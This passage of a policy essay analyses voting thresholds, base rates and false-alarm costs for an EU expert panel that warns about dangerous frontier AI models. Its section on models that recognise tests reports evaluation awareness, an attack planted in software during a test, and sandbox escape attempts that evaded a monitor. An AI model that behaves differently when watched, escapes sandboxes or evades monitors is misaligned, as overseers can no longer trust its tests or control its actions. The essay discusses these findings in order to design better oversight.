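Never acting would lead to a loss of 1,000, from 20 missed warnings at 50 each. Withdrawing every model beyond the middle line would roughly double that loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the general condition for a warning system to beat doing nothing. Under that condition, withdrawals here would reduce the total loss only if the hit rate were at least 19.6 times the false alarm rate. The ratio is 9 for the middle line and 59 for the strict one.

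If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, a second flag would raise the probability of danger from 15.5% to 62%, enough for a withdrawal on these assumptions. The second flag adds much less if both tests share a blind spot or a faulty data set.

The 2% base rate is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody knows what share of frontier models are dangerous. If it were 0.5%, a single flag would mean a 4% chance of danger, and if it were 10%, the chance would be 50%. Members who disagree about a flagged model may really be disagreeing about how common dangerous models are. At a 2% base rate, the cheap inquiry is also just about worth opening for every model, flagged or not, which supports routine inspections.

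### Models that recognise tests

The example assumes that a dangerous model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption has become harder to defend. On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

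A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally, so the 96% does not measure how far the results are off. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring this. An automated judge examined readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

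A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may have come from models that knew they were being tested.

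Test awareness weakens clean results more than it weakens flags. In signal detection terms, a dangerous model that behaves well under test moves its curve towards the safe one. Suppose this cuts the hit rate from 90% to 60% while the false alarm rate stays at 10%. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous would fall modestly, from 15.5% to 11%, while the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous would rise fourfold, from about 0.2% to 0.9%.

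Bad test results lose less of their value as evidence than good ones when a model believes it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task by planting malicious code in software that others relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

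A panel should therefore ask how easily a model could have recognised a test before relying on a good score. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers an open tool that measures how recognisable individual tests are. Monitoring models in use is only a partial substitute for testing. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model declined to try in 64% of all runs, and the tested version had its safeguards switched off.

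### What false alarms do to later trust

The formula treats each warning as a separate event. If a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, it does more harm than *C* accounts for, so the threshold should be higher.

Roulston and Smith built this into their model by assuming that more people obey warnings when the threshold for issuing them is higher. In a simple version, the compliance rate equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 60% gets 60% compliance, and every forecast probability is equally common. If precautions cost much less than the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because people ignore most warnings whatever the forecaster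 does. If dangerous models are rare, an AI panel may gain little from holding back warnings to protect its credibility.

Studies conflict on how strongly people react to false alarms. Most of the data come from tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. In counties where more warnings had been false, people took less protective action (a coefficient of −0.020, *p* = 0.003), which implies roughly 18% lower odds of acting for every ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate. But the actual rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. About 65% of respondents rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though in most areas more than half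 of warnings were false. If people don't notice false alarms, it is unclear how the alarms change their behaviour, and some other difference between counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such link in four online surveys with 4,162 participants in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived where every recorded warning had been false. People who have known almost nothing but false alarms are a poor sample for studying what happens when false alarms become more frequent.

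By contrast, a 2009 analysis of casualty records by Simmons and Sutter, which Lim and colleagues review, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. The analysis controlled for the storms' intensity and the length of advance warning. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The records cover real deaths, but they do not show whether the victims had heard the warning and ignored it.

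In an experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide over many trials whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. More false alarms reduced compliance among the 354 participants, but the effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* reports another experiment, in which drivers who had received a false alert about an approaching emergency vehicle moved over more slowly the next time. Those who had received two were no slower than those who had received one. If that pattern held for an AI panel, most of the drop in response to its warnings would come after the first false alarm.

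These results suggest that false alarms reduce compliance somewhat, but far less than the fable implies. A warning's wording also matters. In the forecasting game in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, advice that included probabilities persuaded people to take precautions more often than flat recommendations did, and advice that combined the two had most of the benefits of each. Openness about the process can also reduce scepticism, according to a briefing on false alarms by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023).

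The AI Office is not much like any of these audiences. It employs specialists, reads the panel's reasons and must decide on every alert. But if it loses confidence in the panel, it can answer each alert with a routine letter, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. The panel's wider reputation may be more fragile, since journalists and politicians will remember a mistaken alert, as they remembered the WHO's influenza alert of 2009.

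### L'Aquila and personal liability

Experts also have to consider the risks to themselves. On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had been predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists regard as unproven. Six days before the disaster, the government's Civil Protection Department convened its commission of risk experts in L'Aquila.

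The experts considered a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out. Before the meeting, however, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax over a glass of wine. Many local families usually slept outdoors after a strong tremor. Relatives of the dead later testified that the reassurance had persuaded their families to stay inside.

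In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had argued that the group assessed the risk superficially and reassured people without good grounds. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the prosecutors had not accused the experts of failing to predict one. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

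After the first verdict, many people predicted that frightened experts would warn about everything. The formula shows why they might, since an expert who faces prison after a missed warning and nothing after a false alarm has a personal threshold for warning close to zero, whatever the consequences for society. The prediction fits what happened in Garfagnana, a district of Tuscany, three months after the verdict. In January 2013, local mayors told residents to leave their homes overnight because of a possible earthquake, and none came.

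People can also be liable for false alarms, since causing one is an offence under Italian law. Prosecutors investigated the civil protection minister, Giuseppe Zamberletti, after he ordered an evacuation of the same district in 1985 and no earthquake followed. The authorities reported Giuliani for the same offence shortly before the L'Aquila earthquake. Experts can avoid both risks by resigning. The physicist Luciano Maiani, who headed the risk commission, resigned the day after the 2012 verdict.

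Liability therefore leads to too many warnings only where the law or public opinion punishes missed warnings more heavily than false alarms. The evidence from Italy is limited to a few episodes, and officials might have evacuated Garfagnana in 2013 even without the threat of prosecution, because they remembered the L'Aquila earthquake. The Australian forecasters are better evidence, because Keith and Mason measured their threshold for issuing a warning. They attribute the 2% threshold to how the forecasters viewed the consequences of a missed event, though these forecasters faced no threat of prosecution.

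For an AI panel, fear of liability would more likely lead to silence. A false alarm harms a known company that has lawyers and can show a clear financial loss. The victims of a missed warning may be scattered across many countries and would struggle to prove that a vote by one of 60 experts had caused their injuries. Legal protection for members who warn in good faith would reduce this bias. It should also cover votes against a warning, or members will have a personal reason to vote yes. The L'Aquila case is also a reason to keep the experts' estimate separate from official reassurance, since an official made the most damaging statement before the experts had met.

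### Losses too large to price

Critics of cost-benefit reasoning object that some harms cannot go into the formula. *L* might stand for thousands of deaths from an engineered pathogen, or for a permanent loss of human control over AI, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against a provider's lost sales. Very large values of *L* also push the bar for a withdrawal close to zero. With *C* at 20, raising *L* from 50 to 50,000 lowers the bar from 29% to 0.04%, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small for a new model. If *L* is infinite, any possibility of danger justifies any warning.

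Any probability threshold for issuing a warning implies how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm, even if the panel declines to put a value on either. A panel that warns only above 50% treats the two as equally bad. A 10% threshold treats a missed warning as nine times as bad, and a 1% threshold treats it as 99 times as bad. Members who cannot put a value on a catastrophe can still say whether they would accept nine false alarms to prevent one catastrophe, and can reject a threshold whose implied ratio they find absurd.

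The problem of infinite losses comes partly from miscounting the losses. *L* covers only the harm that this warning would prevent, and one alert about one model may do little to prevent a catastrophe that several other models could also cause. False alarms can also lead to deaths if hospitals or security teams depend on the model that the Commission withdraws. If a panel warned about every model, its warnings would not help the AI Office decide which to examine first.

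A different reply is to try to avoid the worst outcomes instead of minimising the average loss. Stephenson gives the example of a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% is best for limiting losses in an exceptionally bad month. The gap widens as events become rarer, which supports a lower threshold for catastrophic risks than the standard formula gives. But Stephenson's model assumes many independent events and a user who survives each one, so it offers little guidance on a loss that nobody could recover from.

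These replies don't settle how many mistaken withdrawals Europeans should tolerate to avoid one disaster. That is a political question, and expertise in AI does not qualify anyone to answer it. Roulston and Smith make the same point about weather forecasters, who have already made assumptions about other people's costs when they give a flat yes or no. In the EU, the Commission or the legislature could publish an acceptable ratio of false alarms to disasters avoided for each kind of measure, and the panel could then limit itself to estimating the probability. Until one of them does, each panel member will apply their own ratio, and the vote will mix judgements about the model with judgements about what society should risk.

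## Choosing how many experts must agree

Experts who apply the same standard of evidence can still read the evidence differently, so some will vote against warning about a dangerous model and others will vote to warn about a safe one. The voting threshold determines how many of these mistakes become mistakes of the whole panel. If the threshold is too high, a panel of reasonably good experts can miss most of the dangerous models it reviews.

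### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first result on this question in 1785. His theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently of the others, the group becomes more likely to choose correctly as it grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

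If each expert is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 94% in a group of 61. Larger groups do better because different experts are wrong each time, and the others usually outvote them. But the effect reverses when experts are wrong more often than right. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 61 is right about 22% of the time.

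Work on Condorcet's jury theorem has usually assumed an odd number of voters to avoid ties. *An application of simple majority rule to a group* (2023) shows that this assumption is unnecessary, so the theorem also applies to a panel of 60 experts. Under the EU's rule, a 30–30 tie counts as a decision not to warn.

The theorem gives each expert a single accuracy figure and sets the threshold at one half. This is too simple for a warning panel, because members may be better at recognising safe models than dangerous ones, and a missed warning may be much worse than a false alarm.

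### Error rates for a panel of 60

Suppose each of 60 members votes to warn with probability 0.6 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe, independently of the others. The number of yes votes then follows a binomial distribution. If *h* is the probability that a member votes yes on a dangerous model, the probability of exactly *j* yes votes is

C(60, *j*) × *h*^*j* × (1 − *h*)^(60 − *j*),

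where C(60, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of 60. Adding this up for every *j* below the threshold gives the rate of missed warnings. For false alarms, replace 0.6 with 0.2 and add up the probabilities from the threshold upwards.

| Votes needed | Missed warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one third) | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| 24 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 31 (majority of members) | 7.5% | about 1 in 20 million |
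| 40 (two thirds) | 82% | practically none |

A dangerous model receives 36 yes votes on average, and a safe one receives 12. A two-thirds threshold requires more votes than a dangerous model usually receives, so the panel misses four in five dangerous models even though most of its members recognise the danger. A majority threshold misses far fewer, about one in 13, but it prevents almost no more false alarms than a threshold of 24 votes, where the false alarm rate is already only three in 10,000.

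If the "qualified majority" in the Commission's draft regulation meant two thirds, the change to a simple majority cut missed warnings from 82% to 7.5% on these assumptions. But the best threshold depends heavily on how often AI experts vote yes on dangerous models and how often they do so on safe ones, and nobody has measured either rate.

### Finding the best threshold

Economists have worked out which voting rule minimises the expected loss. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, by Nitzan and Paroush, links the best rule to the decision maker's preferences and each adviser's skill. It shows when to use a simple majority, a qualified majority or a single expert. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the earlier results to a more general setting.

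When all members are equally skilled, the rule follows from the odds that the model is dangerous. In the example, members are three times as likely to vote yes on a dangerous model as on a safe one (0.6 against 0.2), so each yes vote multiplies the odds by 3. They are half as likely to vote no on a dangerous model as on a safe one (0.4 against 0.8), so each no vote halves the odds. Changing one vote from no to yes therefore multiplies the odds by 6.

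Let *f* be the probability that a member votes yes on a safe model, *b* the base rate of dangerous models, and *n* the number of members. As before, *C* is the loss from a false alarm and *L* the net loss from a missed warning. The panel should warn when the odds of danger after the vote exceed *C*/*L*. For *k* yes votes this means

[*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (*h*/*f*)^*k* × [(1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*)]^(*n* − *k*) > *C*/*L*.

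Write *R* for (1 − *b*)*C* / (*bL*), which compares the two losses after weighting each by how often its error can occur. Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives

*k* > {ln *R* + *n* × ln[(1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*)]} / ln[*h*(1 − *f*) / (*f*(1 − *h*))].

If the weighted losses are equal, *R* is 1 and the formula gives *k* > (60 × ln 2) / ln 6, or about 23.2, so the panel should warn at 24 votes. An inquiry with the values assumed earlier (*C* = 1, *L* = 50) and a 2% base rate is very close to this case, with an *R* of 0.98. For a withdrawal (*C* = 20, *L* = 50), *R* rises to 19.6, but the best threshold rises only to 25 votes because each extra vote multiplies the odds by six.

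On these assumptions, 31 votes is the best threshold only if *R* is about 192,000 or more. A ratio that high would be hard to defend for a letter asking for documents.

But with *R* = 1, a majority is the best threshold when experts are equally good at recognising dangerous and safe models. If members vote yes on 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, for example, the best threshold is 31. If they vote yes more readily, on 80% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, it is 37. Panels whose members differ in how readily they vote yes should therefore use different thresholds, even if they have similar skill. The designer could estimate the two rates by asking members to vote on past cases with known outcomes, although there are few such cases for frontier models.

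The formula also assumes that all members are equally accurate. When they differ, the best rule gives a member with accuracy *a* on both kinds of model a weight of ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)]. A specialist who is right 90% of the time outweighs five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. Setting these weights requires a record of each member's past accuracy, which a new AI panel does not have.

### When experts share the same evidence

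Sixty experts' mistakes about a frontier model are unlikely to be independent. The experts rely on the same few test suites, and in the EU's procedure most of them would depend on three colleagues' account of the provider's documents.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this correlated judgement matters. If each vote has variance *v* and any two votes have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the share of yes votes is *v* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*. For *m* independent votes it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

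*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With a correlation of 0.2, 60 experts count as 60/12.8, or about 4.7 independent votes. Doubling the panel to 120 raises the figure only to 4.8, and no panel can exceed 5. Halving the correlation to 0.1 raises the figure for 60 experts to 8.7. Giving members different evidence is therefore more useful than recruiting more members.

The table roughly models such a panel as five independent voters. It uses the same individual rates as before, 0.6 and 0.2, and a 2% base rate.

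| Votes needed out of five | Missed warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 32% | 6% | 19% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.7% | 51% |

Error rates are no longer near zero, as they were with 60 independent votes, so the designer has to choose which error to accept. Base rates and the harm each error would do therefore matter much more.

| Measure, and share of models that are dangerous | Best threshold, 60 independent votes | Best threshold, five independent votes |
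|---|---|---|
| Inquiry, 2% | 24 | 2 |
| Withdrawal, 10% | 24 | 3 |
| Withdrawal, 2% | 25 | 4 |
| Withdrawal, 0.5% | 26 | 5 |

At a 2% base rate, the best threshold for a correlated panel of 60 is now about 24 votes (40%) for an inquiry and about 48 (80%) for a withdrawal. A single threshold for every kind of alert, such as the EU's 31, cannot be close to the best for both. This is a good reason to set separate thresholds, or to state in each alert how many members supported it so that the AI Office can treat 32 votes differently from 55.

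The effective number of votes does not account for how the correlation arises. Suppose that in one case out of five all 60 members repeat the conclusion of a common report, which recommends a warning for 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and that they judge independently in the other four. The correlation is again 0.2, but a 31-vote threshold now misses 14% of dangerous models and gives false alarms for 4% of safe ones. When the report is wrong, all 60 members repeat its error, so no threshold can reduce these rates below 8% and 4%, and the remedy in this case is to check the report.

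Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that Condorcet's assumptions of voter independence and competence are in fundamental tension. On an AI panel, for example, sharing a good test result makes every member better informed but also exposes them all to the same error in the test. Dietrich (2008) goes further and argues that no single notion of probability justifies both assumptions. Across many models, experts may well be right more often than wrong, but their votes will be correlated because some models are deceptive and mislead nearly everyone. For one model with fixed evidence, their remaining errors may be independent, but nobody can assume that the evidence supports the right conclusion.

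The theorem therefore does little to support the claim that a warning is almost certainly right because 31 experts voted for it. It is still useful for comparing thresholds, as long as the designer tries several levels of correlation.

### Voting against one's own evidence

So far we have assumed that each member votes according to their own reading of the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that rational members will sometimes vote against their own reading. They study criminal juries, where many people believe that a unanimity rule protects the innocent but acquits more of the guilty.

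When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror with some evidence of innocence can therefore reason that if their vote matters, 11 other people have seen evidence of guilt and together are more likely to be right. The juror then votes to convict. But if everyone reasoned this way, jurors would vote to convict whatever evidence they had seen, and their votes would give no reason to defer to them. In equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict some of the time.

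A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and each juror has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. A juror whose clue points to innocence then has a 31% chance of voting to convict in a jury of three, 65% in a jury of six and 82% in a jury of 12.

| Jury and rule | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
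|---|---|---|
| 6 jurors, unanimity, honest votes | 0.1% | 88% |
| 6 jurors, unanimity, strategic votes | 19% | 48% |
| 6 jurors, four votes needed | 7% | 26% |
| 12 jurors, unanimity, strategic votes | 21% | 48% |
| 12 jurors, seven votes needed | 4% | 12% |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule convicts more innocent people and acquits more guilty ones than a majority rule does, and the larger jury convicts more innocent people than the smaller one. The same would hold for a panel that required unanimous support for warnings. Members with reassuring evidence would vote yes because they expected someone else to object.

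The same incentive exists at thresholds below unanimity. In the earlier panel of 60 independent members, a vote is decisive at a threshold of 31 only if exactly 30 of the other 59 vote yes. If the remaining member's evidence is reassuring, the panel has 30 alarming and 30 reassuring readings, which together multiply the odds of danger by about 192,000. A strategic member would therefore vote yes whatever their own evidence suggested. At a threshold of 20, a strategic member would vote no even with alarming evidence, because their vote is decisive only if 40 colleagues found nothing alarming.

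When *R* is 1, a threshold of 24 votes creates neither incentive. A decisive member with reassuring evidence faces odds of about 0.7 and should vote no, while one with alarming evidence faces odds of about 4 and should vote yes. The threshold that minimises the expected loss is therefore also one at which members do best by voting honestly, which is another reason to avoid thresholds that are strict only to appear careful.

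Laboratory evidence suggests that people do vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three and six a jury-like task. They varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote and whether members could deliberate first. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

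Unanimity did better in the group decisions than the theory predicts, with fewer wrongful convictions than under majority rule. This contradicts the theory less than it seems to, because a unanimous verdict is very sensitive to how many people vote honestly. In the six-person example, if jurors with a clue of innocence voted to convict 50% of the time instead of 65%, wrongful convictions would fall from 19% to 7.5%. The experiment supports the claim that the voting rule changes how people vote, but it is weaker evidence that unanimity increases wrongful convictions.

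Participants in experiments like these usually know exactly how reliable their information is, but members of an expert panel would not know exactly how often a safety test is right. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, removed the explicit probabilities and found that participants still voted strategically. A designer cannot assume that strategic voting disappears when the evidence is vague.

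### Discussion before the vote

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors never speak to one another, so they have to use the voting rule to infer what their colleagues know. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds a straw poll, a non-binding vote in which each juror first reports what their own evidence suggests. The jurors can then vote on the combined evidence. Jurors who want the same outcome have no reason to lie in the poll, since a lie would only mislead people who share their aims. Coughlan finds that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity minimises the probability of error.

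Coughlan reaches the same conclusion for juries that can end in a mistrial. If conviction and acquittal both require a unanimous vote, a single vote to acquit blocks a conviction but doesn't free the defendant, so jurors have less reason to vote against their evidence. This second argument doesn't apply to a warning panel, because when a vote to warn fails, the panel stays silent and no new panel has to take up the case.

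The straw poll carries over, but only among members who agree on the evidence bar. According to *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013), Coughlan's model also implies that full honesty breaks down if there is any chance that members would disagree after seeing all the evidence. Suppose one member would warn at a 5% chance of danger and another only at 30%. If the combined evidence might put the danger at 15%, the first has a reason to exaggerate the evidence in the straw poll and the second has a reason to play it down. An AI panel is very likely to contain members with different bars, because the AI Act doesn't set one for them.

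Deimen and colleagues show that committee members who disagree can still be honest with each other when their evidence is more detailed. In their model, a defendant may be guilty in one of two incompatible ways, and evidence of guilt is stronger when it all points to the same one. Suppose a panel of experts is assessing an AI model that is equally likely to be safe, dangerous through cyberattacks or dangerous through biological weapons, and each expert's reading is right 60% of the time. If three readings all point to cyberattacks, there is a 3.4% chance that the model is safe. If one of the three points to biological weapons instead, the chance rises to 7.7%. Members who invent evidence therefore risk contradicting their colleagues and weakening their own case.

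This suggests asking members to report a specific danger and the evidence for it before they vote. It is harder to get away with exaggerating a claim like "I found that the model can disable its monitor" than one like "I am worried". Other work also gives some reason to expect honesty. Deimen and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Goeree and Yariv in which committee members with differing preferences often told the truth and gave substantial weight to what others revealed. They also cite a 2006 model by Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which uncertainty about colleagues' preferences can make full honesty possible, though not when the vote must be unanimous.

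Feddersen also said in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that requiring unanimity seems to encourage good discussion less well than some people had thought.

However, discussion makes members' judgements more correlated. If a persuasive member speaks first, the other 59 can end up adopting that member's reading of the evidence. The panel can limit this by collecting written estimates from every member before anyone speaks, then sharing them, discussing the differences and holding the binding vote. The written estimates also record how far members agreed before they influenced one another.

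### The case for a supermajority

Supporters of a two-thirds rule can argue that it makes warnings more credible. In the table for five independent votes, only 19% of warnings are right when three votes are enough, compared with 51% when four are needed. An AI Office with a small staff would have good reason to take a four-vote warning more seriously, and a provider would find it harder to dismiss as the view of one faction. However, requiring four votes also raises missed warnings from 32% to 66%.

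The panel could gain much of that credibility without a higher threshold by stating the number of votes in the alert. A warning that 48 of 60 members supported is equally strong evidence whether the rule required 31 votes or 40. A higher threshold still helps if officials or journalists ignore the count and treat every alert alike, or if an alert has serious consequences before anyone checks it. A two-thirds threshold is therefore easier to defend for a warning that calls for a model's withdrawal than for one that calls for an inquiry.

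A supermajority also gives some protection against *capture*, in which an outside interest controls some of the votes. A company that wanted an alert against a competitor would need to win over more members. But the same rule makes alerts easier to block.

| Votes needed out of 60 | Members needed to force an alert | Members needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 41 |
| 31 | 31 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 21 |

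A provider under scrutiny would want the experts not to issue an alert, and providers have more money and closer ties to the experts than most groups that might want a false alert. Suppose ten of the 60 members always vote no and the other 50 vote independently as before. The rate of missed warnings rises from 7.5% to 55% at a threshold of 31 votes, and from under 0.1% to about 3% at a threshold of 24. The EU's rules on conflicts of interest reduce this danger, but they cannot exclude a member who hopes to work for the provider later.

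Capture also changes how much we can infer from agreement. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan's explanation is that a ruler who controls the court can easily produce a unanimous verdict, while a lone dissent shows that the judges were free to disagree. In the model, honest judges vote independently, but with some probability the whole court is under outside control and convicts regardless of guilt.

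Suppose each of 23 honest judges is right 70% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that someone controls all the judges. A unanimous vote to convict then raises the odds of guilt by less than 3%, whereas a vote of 22 to one multiplies them by about 53 million. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that honest judges make their errors independently, and no real court could justify such confidence. But when total control is a realistic possibility, a unanimous vote can still be weaker evidence of guilt than a nearly unanimous one.

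Dewan's rule applies to courts under pressure to convict. Members of an AI panel would more often be under pressure to stay silent, so the suspicious result there is a unanimous vote against warning. Officials should not treat such a vote as strong evidence of safety unless they are confident that members were free to dissent.

### Letting a minority trigger a warning

One argument for a threshold below half is that, in the binomial example, requiring 24 votes leads to fewer total errors than requiring 31. Another is that a few members may hold most of the knowledge about a particular danger. On a broad panel whose members specialise in engineering, auditing or social effects, perhaps a quarter could recognise a new technique for attacking industrial control systems.

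Suppose 15 specialists all recognise the danger and vote yes, while the other 45 experts cannot tell and each have a 20% chance of voting yes, as they would for a safe model. The alert would then get 24 yes votes on average. The group would miss the danger in 99% of cases with a threshold of 31 votes, and in 4% with a threshold of 20. The specialists might win more votes by persuading their colleagues, but that takes time, and colleagues who could not check the evidence might reasonably hesitate.

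A low threshold becomes riskier when members can propose alerts repeatedly. In the example where experts judge independently, a threshold of 20 votes gives each safe model a 1.1% chance of a false alarm. Over 50 ballots on safe models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%, compared with 1.5% at a threshold of 24. Correlated judgement increases the risk, because a misleading test could persuade a third of the panel at once.

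A determined faction of twenty members who require very little evidence could send an alert about every new model, and the AI Office would then learn little from any of them. Officials would also not see how many colleagues disagreed, as with an open letter. A minority trigger should therefore include a vote of the full panel, with the numbers for and against and a short statement from each side.

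The panel can also limit the damage by giving a minority's vote a modest effect. The EU already does this for document requests, which one third of the members can authorise and the AI Office can refuse. A stronger version would oblige the AI Office to open an inquiry whenever 20 members asked for one, and would keep the 31-vote threshold for alerts that propose restrictions on a model. Even a 7% chance that the minority is right would be well above the 2% evidence bar for an inquiry. Staff time limits the number of inquiries, so the rules might let each member support only a few such requests a year, with an exception for new evidence about a model the panel has already examined.

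## Setting the quorum and counting absent members

The comparison of thresholds so far is based on all 60 experts voting. In practice, some will be ill or travelling, some will have a conflict of interest, and others will abstain. If an alert needs 31 votes whatever the turnout, as in the EU, each missing vote has the same effect as a vote against it.

### How absences raise the threshold

If only 48 of the 60 members can vote, the 31 votes needed for an alert amount to 65% of those voting. If only 40 can vote, the share rises to 78%, which is stricter than a two-thirds rule. With 30 voters, an alert is impossible even if all of them want one.

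The table shows how many dangerous models the panel would miss. It uses the earlier example, in which members judge independently and each votes for a warning on 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones.

| Members voting | Share of voters needed to reach 31 | Missed warnings if 31 votes are needed | Missed warnings if a majority of votes cast is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
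| 48 | 65% | 69% | 10% |
| 40 | 78% | 98% | 13% |
| 30 | impossible | 100% | 18% |

Requiring a majority of votes cast works much better when experts are absent, and its false alarm rate stays below one in 10,000 in every row. Correlated judgement would raise both kinds of error, but absences would then affect the quality of the decision less. At the earlier correlation of 0.2, losing 20 of the 60 experts lowers the effective number of votes only from 4.7 to about 4.5, but it makes a fixed threshold of 31 votes far harder to reach.

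There are still reasons to count all members. An expert who finds a draft alert unconvincing may not bother to attend, so some absences amount to votes against it. The rule also prevents a small group from speaking for the whole panel. Absences also may not be random, although the table assumes they are. If the cybersecurity specialists are the busiest members, a vote on a cyber risk is less reliable without them, even when turnout is high.

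### Members with conflicts of interest

Recusal means a member sits out a decision because of a conflict of interest. The European Commission's regulation makes the panel's secretariat responsible for identifying and managing conflicts, and experts must update their declarations of interest whenever their circumstances change. The regulation does not specify whether a member with a conflict may vote on an alert, or whether a recused member still counts when the panel calculates its majority.

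Read literally, the rule lowers the number of votes an alert needs when experts resign, but not when they are recused. If 12 experts resign and the Commission has not yet replaced them from its reserve list, the panel has 48 members and an alert needs 25 votes. If the same 12 are recused, they remain members, so the alert still needs 31 votes.

Counting recused members in the total makes it easier for a provider to block an alert by creating conflicts of interest. Suppose 36 members favour an alert and 24 oppose it. A provider that created conflicts for six supporters, for example by funding their laboratories, would defeat the alert, because the remaining 30 votes are not a majority of 60. If recused members did not count, the provider would have to create conflicts for 12 supporters. The ban on contracts that could affect an expert's independence limits this tactic, but a provider could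 still fund an expert's department or a close relative's employer.

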